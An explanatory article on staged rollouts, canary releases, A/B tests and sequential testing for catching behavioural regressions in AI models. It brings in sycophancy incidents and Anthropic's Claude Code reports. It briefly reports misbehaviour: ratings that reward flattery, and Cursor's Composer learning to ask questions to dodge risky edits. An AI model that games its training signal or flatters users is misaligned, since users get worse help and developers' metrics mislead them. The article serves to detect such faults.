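# Staged rollouts and online metrics for catching regressions in AI models

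## How a model update is released in stages

In a staged rollout, the developer of an online service releases a change to a small share of users, checks the results, and widens the share in steps until everyone has it. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants release new versions of their models this way to limit the damage from a regression, which is anything the new version does worse than the one it replaces. If a regression turns up early, the developer can return users to the earlier version (a rollback) before most of them encounter the problem.

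Staged rollouts come from web software, where a regression usually appears as a crash, an error page or a delay. A chatbot can fail in those ways too, but it can also start to flatter users more, refuse harmless requests or write poorer code. These behavioural regressions are hard to catch because the servers keep running normally.

A staged rollout ends, if all goes well, with every user on the new version. Staged access is a different practice, in which a developer withholds a capable model, or some of its abilities, from most people to limit misuse. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in successively larger versions over about nine months. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

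### What counts as an update

A model update is any change to the system that answers users. The most obvious change is new weights, the numbers set by training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each combining small training adjustments that staff had first tested separately. A developer can also change an assistant's behaviour without training, by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), changing a default setting, or altering the software that runs the model on its servers.

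Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned in the spring of 2026 that these smaller changes can noticeably affect users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to how long its coding assistant reasons by default before answering. On 4 March the company lowered this setting from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium had given slightly weaker results and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

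The second change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the assistant to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the release, two models scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, deliberately produced a larger effect by adding general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open models and rerunning the same tests. On a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents, one model fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format, however, improved both models at extracting data. Thirty cases per task are enough to show that a prompt edit can help one task and harm another, but too few to estimate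 how often this happens in real products, and Commey does not try to.

Serving software can have similar effects. In August 2025, a faulty server configuration at Anthropic caused some Claude models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic, 2025). *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) points out that providers keep altering hosted models without announcing a new version, so a customer's application can start misbehaving even though the customer changed nothing.

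### The steps in order

Developers first test an update offline, before any user sees it, by running the new version on fixed sets of questions. Commey recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. OpenAI's offline tests cover mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch. In May 2025, however, it wrote that these mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and that it used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress.

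Next the developer's own staff use the new version. At OpenAI, experienced model designers hold "vibe checks", in which they talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as intended. Staff can miss bugs, as happened at Anthropic in 2026 when a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning. An unrelated experiment on internal servers made the bug hard to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact build that customers get.

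In replay, a newer step, the developer takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and searches the new replies for bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one version. Web engineers had long used a similar method called traffic teeing, copying live requests to the new software and discarding its responses. Users never see the replayed replies, so replay gives no evidence of how they would react to them.

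In the next stage, the canary release, engineers give the update to a small group of real users for the first time and watch for problems. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it performs there. The users or servers with the change are the canary, and the rest are the control.

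An A/B test may follow, or may run on the same small group. It randomly splits users into two groups, called arms, gives one the old version and the other the new, and compares the outcomes. OpenAI compares engagement metrics, which measure how much people use the product, and approval signals, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between two answers shown side by side.

If the results are good, the developer widens the release in steps. At each step, the developer waits for a fixed time, called the soak period, before deciding whether to go further. Monitoring continues after full release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, treats production monitoring as a separate stage and recommends that the logs of AI agents record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the tools and the policies. Engineers can use that record to trace a later complaint to the update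 that caused it.

Teams can roll back an update at any point. Careful teams write down in advance which signal, at which level, will trigger a rollback. On a website, rolling back can be as simple as redirecting traffic to servers that still run the old version. It can be slower with a large model. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### A worked schedule

Suppose an assistant has 2 million daily users who each send five messages a day, for a total of 10 million. An update contains a fault that spoils one answer in fifty. The developer plans to release the update in four stages and run an A/B test in the third. The test will include guardrail metrics, which must not get worse regardless of the result on the main metric.

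| Share of users | Users on the new version | Soak period | Check | Spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 1 day | Crashes, failed requests, delays, empty answers, refusals | 2,000 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 3 days | The same, plus thumbs-down ratings and a staff review of sample answers | 30,000 |
| 25% | 500,000 | 7 days | A/B test on the main metric and the guardrail metrics | 350,000 |
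| 100% | 2,000,000 | 14 days, with the old version on standby | Monitoring and user reports | 200,000 a day |

If the developer had released the update to everyone at once, users would have received 200,000 spoiled answers on the first day. A check that catches the fault at the 1% stage cuts that to 2,000. If the first two checks miss the fault, the total reaches 382,000 by the end of the third stage, so most of the benefit depends on what the early checks can detect.

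The table adds checks as the group grows, following Google's advice to start with the clearest signs of failure and add subtler measures after the first stage. Google also warns against relying on the average for the whole service. In its example, a canary with 5% of traffic fails on 20% of requests, which raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point and may look like ordinary noise. The same fault would affect 0.02% of all answers in the first stage of the invented schedule. To see it, engineers have to separate the figures by version. They also have to compare both versions over the same period, because comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would mix the effect of the update with that of the weekend.

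The schedule takes eleven days to reach everyone. Google recommends running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals. If the developer follows that advice, it could ship fewer than three updates a month. That creates pressure to shorten the soak periods or put more changes into each release, which makes it harder to find the change that caused the harm.

### Why each user stays on one version

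Developers usually assign each user, rather than each message, to a version. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes systems that select users by account identifier and release a change to a limited group, usually 1% to 10%, before expanding further. One simple method converts each identifier into a number from 0 to 99 that looks random but never changes for that account. At the 1% stage, users with the number 0 get the new version. At 5%, the developer adds the numbers 1 to 4, so nobody who already has the update loses it.

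The comparison would be less reliable if one person's requests went to both versions. Google gives the example of a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control. The canary's response may change what the client sends next, and so change the control's behaviour. This would happen constantly in a chat, because the model reads the earlier answers before writing the next one. A flattering reply from the new version would become part of the old version's input. Slower outcomes, such as whether a person returns the next day, would also be hard to attribute to either version if that person had used both.

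Sticky routing, which tends to send a user's requests to the same servers, concentrates harm on the same people. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, at first about 0.8% of those to one model. Because the routing was sticky, a user whose first message went to the wrong servers was likely to have later messages sent there too. Some users got repeated bad answers while others got normal service, so their reports seemed to contradict one another.

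### Canary releases and A/B tests

Web companies call the first machines or users to receive a change "canaries", after the caged birds that miners carried underground to detect dangerous gases. According to ACM Queue (2018), John Scott Haldane proposed the use of canaries, which succumb to gas sooner than people, in 1913. Google found that new software and new configurations triggered most of its incidents, and it describes how to release changes in stages in its books on site reliability engineering, its discipline for keeping large services running. It typically installs a new server program on a few machines in one data centre, observes them for a set time, then expands to the whole data centre and finally to the rest of the world. Its tools automatically reverse the change if the machines malfunction.

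Developers use a canary release to decide whether it is safe to continue a rollout, and an A/B test to decide whether the new version is better. The two can run on the same equipment, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", but *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to keep them apart. A canary should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to gather enough data, and using one group for both can distort the results. Developers may still release an update that ties in an A/B test, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, but they should stop the release if a canary shows harm.

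A canary meant to catch bad behaviour in a language model needs much of the data and time of an A/B test, so it loses most of its speed advantage. For web services, Google prefers canary signals such as the response code, which records whether a request succeeded, and the response time. These signals miss a false or flattering answer, which arrives in the usual time with the code for success. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) observed that a new model or prompt is rarely clearly "working" or "broken", because almost any change makes some answers better and others worse. Engineers therefore have to measure many answers to identify a regression.

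*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that studies of canary releases mostly concern software judged on system or engagement metrics, and that little formal work has examined how well the method transfers to models when the incoming data are also changing. Anthropic was already making spot checks and deploying to small canary groups first when its models had faults in August 2025. Its tests still missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

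### How common the practice is

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were building products on language models, then surveyed staff across the company. They received 332 responses, 182 of them on language-model work. Every team they interviewed used canary releases. Updates pass through groups called rings, starting inside the company, and one engineer described the wait as a "breaking in, burning in, stabilization period". Some products also go to customers who have signed confidentiality agreements and report what fails.

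A/B tests were less common. Only 36.7% of respondents had tried them to compare versions, though all of those found them at least somewhat useful. Almost a third (30.3%) agreed that online metrics give weak signals about the quality of a model's output. Both adoption figures come from one large company, Microsoft, and fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied. Canary releases were already standard practice there, so their use by every interviewed team is weak evidence about firms without the infrastructure for them.

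Newer surveys give more detail on how teams judge a model than on how they release it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that human review was the most common way to evaluate AI agents, ahead of scoring by another model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise found through interviews that product teams relied on intuition, user feedback and expert opinion but hoped to automate more. In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 31% of respondents did not evaluate model outputs at all and 41% did not monitor their systems in production. A team without monitoring can still release an update to 1% of its users first, but it has no measurements for deciding whether to continue.

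## What a small group of users can reveal, and how soon

During a canary release, a developer learns of a harm only if someone in the small group suffers it and some record of it reaches the company. When the developer relies on complaints, the expected number is a simple product:

Expected reports per week = users on the new version × weekly rate of the harm × share of affected users who report it

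Suppose 10 million people use an assistant each week and 1% of them, or 100,000, have the new version. If the update harms one user in 10,000 each week, it harms ten of them a week. If one in a hundred of the people harmed complains, the developer can expect about one report every ten weeks. After full release, the same update would harm 1,000 people and produce about ten reports each week.

Reports arrive at irregular times, so a one-week canary has roughly a 10% chance of producing even one. A single complaint would rarely be enough to confirm a regression, because people complain about the old version too. Even the ten weekly reports after full release could go unnoticed if users already send 50 similar complaints in a normal week, since that number varies by about seven in either direction by chance.

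The reporting share is the least certain of the three inputs. It may also be lowest for the most serious harms, since a user whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may never connect the decision to the flattery.

### What the absence of reports rules out

If a developer watches *n* users and finds no case of a harm, then by the statistical rule of three, the harm's true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule follows because the chance that none of the *n* users experiences a harm with rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3.

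If 100,000 users have the update for a week without a case of harm, the developer can rule out harms that affect more than about one user in 33,000. That holds only if the developer would have noticed every case. If users report only 1% of cases, a week without reports rules out only harms that affect more than one user in 333. The update could have harmed almost 300 of the 100,000 users without anyone reporting it.

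### Measuring a harm directly

A developer can avoid depending on complaints by running a classifier, a program that labels conversations, on both versions and comparing the share of users it flags. The necessary group size depends on two error rates. A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical versions. A test with 80% power detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. With those settings, each arm needs about

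*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users, where *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. If a harm affects 0.07% of weekly users and an update doubles it, the developer needs about 34,000 users per arm, among whom the classifier would flag about 24 on the old version and 48 on the new one. A canary with 100,000 users is large enough to show this within a week. For a 10% rise, from 0.07% to 0.077%, the developer needs about 2.35 million users per arm. The two arms together would take up almost half of the 10 million users.

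OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, partly the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the 0.07% to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

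These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. An update could leave the share at 0.07% and still give those people worse answers, so the developer also has to measure the quality of the answers. In a canary with 100,000 users, about 70 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the share of them who get a bad answer doubled from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 200 such people on each version to detect the change. That would take a week with about 280,000 users on each version.

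OpenAI therefore adds offline tests built from difficult cases. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, its automated graders judged that the previous GPT-5 model complied with the desired behaviour 27% of the time and the updated one 92%. To find 1,000 users with such signs in live traffic, a developer would have to observe about 1.4 million people for a week. Because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke failures, the scores do not measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

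Classifier errors further increase the number of users needed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 63 people correctly and 100 wrongly. If the real cases double, the flags rise only from 163 to 226, and the developer needs about 77,000 users per arm to detect the change, instead of 34,000 with a perfect classifier. OpenAI accepts some false flags because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases. Even OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

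### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

To turn these counts into a rollback trigger, a team has to choose a signal, a threshold, an acceptable false-alarm rate, a deadline, and a rule for what to do if there is too little evidence by then.

Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to monitoring a rollout because their stated error rate holds only if the team checks the results once. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. When a 5% test compares two identical versions, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and twenty raise it to about 25%.

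Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how developers at Netflix repeated tests they were supposed to run once, hoping to catch regressions early. Repeating the tests caused false alarms, which sent engineers searching for faults that did not exist and could erode trust in the canary. Waiting for one final test avoids these false alarms, but if a release is badly broken, users stay on it until the scheduled end.

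### How a sequential test works

A sequential test allows a decision after every observation. The classic form, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares two explanations of the data. Suppose the old version is known to fail on 1% of answers and the team wants to catch a rise to 2%. The test starts with a ratio of 1. After each answer, the software multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result at a 2% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. A failure doubles the ratio, and a good answer lowers it by about 1%.

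The team rolls back if the ratio reaches 16 and accepts the update if it falls to 0.21. With these boundaries, the test raises a false alarm in about 5% of harmless releases and misses about 20% of releases with the fault, even if the software checks after every answer. When the fault is real, the test takes about 490 answers on average, compared with about 790 for a test that has the same error rates but checks only once.

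Uber uses a sequential likelihood ratio test in its automated rollouts. The test compares two groups of users because Uber does not know the normal rate in advance. Its signals include crashes, frozen apps and events such as a trip request. Some metrics are noisier than others, so Uber sets a separate threshold for each, and its system reverts a feature when the two groups differ by more than that threshold. For a metric with an average of about 0.8 and a 3% threshold, the test needs about 18,000 users across both groups before Uber calls the release safe with 90% confidence. Uber credits the system with thousands of autonomous rollouts and a doubling of release speed, but does not publish how many regressions the system missed.

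A stricter boundary means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the time between the developer releasing a regression and recognizing it. The table continues the example of failures rising from 1% to 2%. The answer counts are approximate, and each setting misses about 20% of real faults.

| False alarms allowed per metric | Ratio that triggers a rollback | Average answers before a decision, if the fault is real | Chance of at least one false rollback across 20 independent metrics |
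|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 490 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 810 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1,280 | 2% |

A team that watches 20 metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly stop most of its harmless releases. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts false alarms on each metric fiftyfold but makes the wait only 2.6 times as long. If the 100,000 canary users each send 20 messages a week, the extra answers needed arrive within about four minutes.

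For a harm that doubles from 0.07% to 0.14% of weekly users, the same change lengthens the average wait from about 12 hours to 31 hours. Both figures assume the team knows the old rate exactly and has a perfect classifier, so a real comparison would take longer.

### What confidence sequences add

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Engineers can therefore check it continuously, both to detect a difference and to see how large it might be. They can also stop the test when the result is good. In the version by Lindon and colleagues, the canary passes once the whole interval for the difference lies within a tolerance chosen in advance.

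Allowing for repeated checks makes the intervals wider. By the paper's formulas, with 10,000 observations and a 5% error rate, the band around a measured distribution is about twice as wide as the band for a single look. Matching the single-look precision would take roughly four times as much data. Large regressions still show up quickly. In one Netflix canary, the test took 11 seconds to flag a bug that stopped some devices from playing videos. In another, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Netflix's earlier approach would have needed 30 minutes or more.

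Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because an average can hide harm to a minority. Two versions may have the same average start-up delay while one makes a few viewers wait far longer. Similarly, a chatbot update could slightly improve most answers and badly worsen a few, leaving the average rating unchanged.

Both Netflix detections relied on events that arrive many times a second. The method takes longer on rarely used devices, and in a long test, changing usage patterns can break its assumption that events arrive at a steady underlying rate. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows, on data from a streaming canary, that adjusting for each device's results before the test shortened the wait. This should help less with rare harms, because almost every user's earlier record would show no incident.

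Outcomes can also be delayed. A user who joined the test an hour ago has had little time to complain, and the update itself may make complaints arrive sooner or later. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, handle this by estimating the total each version would have produced by a given date if every user who had entered by then had received it. They build a confidence sequence for each version and then combine them. The result covers only outcomes up to that date. Which version looks better may depend on how long the team waits, so Lindon and Kallus advise against treating an early lead as final and suggest that teams may often need to follow every user for a fixed period.

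### Choosing windows and margins for a model release

Simpler release rules use a fixed cutoff score with no stated error rate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a rule for an application built on a language model, which calls for a rollback when a measure named evidence coverage falls below 56% (70% of the 80% target). Over four weeks and 38 test runs, it called for a rollback twice, in the first two runs, when coverage was 50%. No version that passed triggered a rollback later. However, the same rule determined both whether a version passed and whether it later needed a rollback, and it ran before production, so the result is little evidence about regressions that users would have noticed.

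A team that rolls back a new model whenever it scores more than a fixed margin below the old one may make more mistakes than it realizes. Suppose the two models are equally accurate, and on 10% of cases exactly one of them is right. If the team compares them on 300 cases with a margin of three percentage points, it will roll back the harmless update about 5% of the time. With a one-point margin, that rises to about 29%. A five-point margin almost eliminates false rollbacks, but the team would then catch a model that is truly three points worse only about 14% of the time, compared with about half the time using the three-point margin.

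*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests such choices in simulation. It uses 13 long sequences of records, such as flight delays and electricity prices, in which the pattern to be predicted may change over time. When the simulated system retrains its model, it sends 20% of cases to the new version and compares the old and new versions on a few hundred cases with known correct answers. It then gives the new version all the traffic for a second, longer check. If the answers arrive too slowly, the system rolls back to the old version. The system also checks the margin several times, which the paper acknowledges produces more false rollbacks than checking once. The paper suggests a confidence sequence as a better-calibrated alternative.

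The researchers varied the canary share from 10% to 40%, the rollback margin from one to five points, and the length of both checks. They scored each setting by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% raised the score by the equivalent of 12,384 correct predictions on one sequence and lowered it by 2,945 on another. Ten of the 21 settings they changed one at a time helped on one group of sequences and hurt on the other. They therefore advise teams to repeat the tests on their own data before trusting any default.

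The paper also found that removing the canary, and with it any chance of a rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 sequences when retraining was cheap, because the canary had rejected many updates that would have helped. This is a weak argument against canaries for chatbots. In the simulation, the old model was often deteriorating, every mistake counted equally, and the correct answer always arrived eventually. A chatbot's developer usually has no correct answers to check against, and one harmful reply may matter far more than many mediocre ones.

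Another result probably transfers better. Spreading the canary's cases evenly over time made its accuracy estimate 2.3 times more precise, but this did not lead to better decisions on the electricity data. The researchers suggest that a precise measurement of 300 cases can still mislead when the next 10,000 are different.

### Five to ten per cent for a day or two

Commey recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24–48 hours while watching delays, error rates and user feedback. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives similar advice for business software, using 10% as its example and including automatic rollback, but doesn't specify how long to monitor. Neither source offers data to support its numbers, but we can calculate which regressions such rollouts would catch.

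The table applies the rule to the service with 10 million weekly users, each sending 20 messages a week. It assumes an equally large control group, perfect classifiers and an 80% chance of detection.

| Regression | Data needed per arm | 5% for 24 hours | 10% for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests rise from 0.5% to 1% | 4,700 answers | Caught in about 5 minutes | Caught in 2–3 minutes |
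| Thumbs-down ratings rise from 0.2% to 0.22% of answers | 820,000 answers | Caught in about 14 hours | Caught in about 7 hours |
| Users with a harm that a classifier can see rise from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 users for a week | Caught in about 11 hours | Caught in about 6 hours |
| The same harm rises from 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.35 million users for a week | Missed | Missed |
| A new harm to 1 user in 10,000 a week, which 1% of those affected report | At least one report | 7% chance | 25% chance |

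The times for ratings are too short, because one user's answers tend to be similar and so add less information than the same number of answers from different people. For the harm with a starting rate of 0.07%, the smallest rise the rule could reliably catch is about 65% at the low end of the recommended range and about 30% at the high end. The rule is therefore good at finding crashes, failed requests and changes that many users dislike. It can also catch a large increase in a rare harm if the developer has a classifier for it.

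How much a given percentage can reveal also depends on the size of the service. A company with 10,000 weekly users that follows the generous version of the rule collects the equivalent of about 290 users observed for a week. By the rule of three, if none of them suffers a particular harm, the company can exclude only harms that affect more than about 1% of users each week. It would learn more by giving the update to half its users for longer, though any fault would then reach more people. A developer of any size could instead define the soak period as a number of users or events and wait as long as it takes to reach that number.

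A two-day canary test cannot cover both the working week and the weekend, and it gives users little time to notice a gradual decline. Anthropic took about five weeks to reverse its change to Claude Code's default reasoning setting. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may take months to appear, and a larger canary group would not make them appear sooner.

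## A/B tests on live users

Once a canary release has shown no obvious harm, a developer can run an A/B test to learn whether the update is an improvement. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) draws on thousands of such tests at Microsoft, including many on its search engine, Bing. It treats a week as the shortest useful run because people behave differently on different days.

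### How developers build the test

Random assignment and a control arm that runs over the same days ensure that holidays, news and outages affect both versions alike. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a comparison without this protection, between use of a sports statistics assistant in July 2026 and use of an improved version in October. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, and users asked 1.36 times as many questions. But fans follow different competitions in July and October, so much of the gain may come from the time of year.

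Before the test starts, the team chooses one main metric, because if it chose from many metrics afterwards, it would often find a "significant" improvement by chance. The team also chooses guardrail metrics. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of lessons from Microsoft's experiments, gives page loading time as a guardrail for Bing. For a chatbot, the guardrails might include response time, refusals of harmless requests and conversations that a safety classifier flags.

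When the results arrive, the team first checks that the arms have the planned sizes. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service where digital presenters talk to customers. The plan was to give the new system to 20% of visitors. Of 1,976,770 visitors, 395,276 got it, 78 fewer than planned. Chance typically produces a gap of about 560, so the split looks sound.

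If the new system had crashed for 1% of its visitors before the software recorded them, its arm would have been about 3,200 people short. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million tests. Missing users are rarely a random sample. If an update freezes on old phones, the affected users drop out of the data and the update looks better than it is.

Kohavi and colleagues also recommend continuously running A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version. If significant differences turn up more than the expected 5% of the time, the software has a fault in how it assigns users or calculates results.

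Faulty recording can also create a difference. The number of recorded clicks rose when Microsoft added code that slightly delayed clicks on search results. When a user leaves a page, some browsers cancel the message that reports the click, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive. A chatbot update that changes when the app records a chat message or a rating could cause the same error.

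### What each kind of metric registers

OpenAI examines thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Developers also look at records of what users do with an answer and at grades from a second model.

Nahar and colleagues found that many Microsoft product teams relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings despite very low response rates. People who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and their ratings don't measure how everyone else felt.

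*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports further biases in ratings of Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and rated the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the ratings rewarded flattery.

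The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied greatly with what people were doing, such as romantic role-play or making images. This can distort an A/B test even if the new version answers every request as well as the old one. Suppose users approve of 90% of the images they rate and 70% of the role-play replies. If each kind supplies half the ratings, overall approval is 80%. If an update attracts more role-play, raising its share of the ratings to 70%, approval falls to 76%.

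A choice between two answers avoids that problem because both answers respond to the same message. The differences between models are often small, though. Before launch, Meta's evaluators compared several new models with their predecessors, and the new one won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. A developer needs about 4,900 votes to tell a true win rate of 52% from 50%. Individual votes are also noisy. In one Meta experiment, training raised a preference model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59% on pairs labelled by one randomly chosen annotator of the three.

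Meta continued each test conversation with one of the two answers at random, regardless of which one the evaluator preferred, so that the history would not favour either model. In a live product that continues from the answer the user chose, each vote affects the next comparison. A choice also concerns only a single reply, and cannot show whether that reply was true or whether the user would still want that kind of reply a month later.

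Usage metrics cover everyone in the test, including people who never rate anything. Nie and colleagues use two, engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose half of 100 users send 20 messages each and the other half send two, for an average of 11. If an update drives away 25 of the light users, the average among the remaining 75 rises to 14. Breadth would fall, so it is useful to report both.

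Return rates usually change very little. *SERM* (2026) reports a search update that reduced negative feedback by 1.2% and raised the share of users who returned within 14 days by 0.0359%. If half of a service's users normally return, a developer would need about 120 million users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small. A 1% rise would require about 157,000 per arm. Most developers can therefore detect only fairly large changes in return rates.

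Data on user behaviour is more plentiful than ratings. Meta records whether a user asks for a new answer or continues within ten minutes. Many Microsoft teams track whether people notice a feature, try it and keep what it produces, and some count how often the model apologises. These signals are ambiguous because a person who leaves after one answer may have given up or solved the problem, and a person who asks for another answer may be curious.

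Coding assistants give clearer signals because developers can see whether the code survives, but an acceptance rate can still mislead without the number of suggestions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, announced in September 2025 that its new autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes mean that users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users still benefited from seeing far fewer unwanted suggestions.

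*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a more serious case, in which Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor trains Composer partly on how users respond to its edits, and the model was not penalised for code it did not write. An A/B test that compared only the share of edits users kept might have favoured this version. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, then changed the training.

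Developers can also have a second model grade live answers. About a quarter (24.8%) of the Microsoft respondents had tried this, partly because privacy rules prevented staff from reading customers' conversations. One team gets a daily chart of answer quality without storing the conversations. Almost two thirds of respondents agreed that language models were unreliable graders, and some interviewees described graders that judged similar answers differently. Nahar and colleagues also cite research showing that a grader may favour answers it would be likely to write itself. This could raise the scores of a new version from the same model family as the grader.

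*SkillChain* (2026) tested a grader for a shopping assistant against human judgements. Excluding ties, the grader and the humans preferred the same answer 82% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time on one of the four qualities measured. Like classifier errors, these mistakes make real differences harder to detect. If users would prefer the new version 55% of the time and the grader erred at random in 18% of cases, the measured preference would be about 53%. The developer would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons to detect the difference.

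Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several signals. This has caught regressions where the code satisfied an automated grader but worked poorly for developers. Agreement among metrics is weaker evidence when they share a bias. If people like flattery, a more flattering model could improve its ratings, side-by-side results and return rates together.

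### The Bing bug

In one Bing experiment, a bug caused the search engine to show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that users who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and that they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results. Bing's leaders judged its progress largely by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the broken version looked better by the company's own measures.

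To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries in an A/B test is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes without any. The number of users cannot show which version is better, because the developer decides how many users each arm has. Queries per session is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing wanted queries per session to be low, provided that users completed their tasks. It therefore chose sessions per user as a key part of its main metric, reasoning that satisfied people would come back more often.

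Suppose users of the normal version have ten sessions a month with two queries each, for a total of 20 queries. With the bug, they have 9.5 sessions with 2.4 queries each, for a total of 22.8. Queries have risen by 14%, but sessions have fallen by 5%, and the team would stop the release because of the drop in sessions.

A longer test narrows the confidence interval for most metrics, but the interval for the percentage change in sessions per user stayed about as wide over 31 days. This happened because the differences between frequent and occasional users kept growing. To get a more precise answer, a team has to put more users in the test at once.

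*Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, explains that a company that judged changes by revenue alone could end up covering its site in advertisements. Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of the user's experience. Bing (2013) describes a test that added links to advertisements. Revenue rose, but the user metrics got worse, probably because the ads took up more space. After the team reduced the average number of ads per search, the revised version earned tens of millions of dollars more a year with no measurable harm to users.

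Sessions per user works as a metric for a search engine because people generally notice bad results and can go elsewhere. A chatbot's users may not notice a confident mistake, and they may return more often to a model that agrees with them. The metric would fall after an update that annoys people, but it could also rise after one that pleases them but serves them worse.

### Distortions special to chatbots

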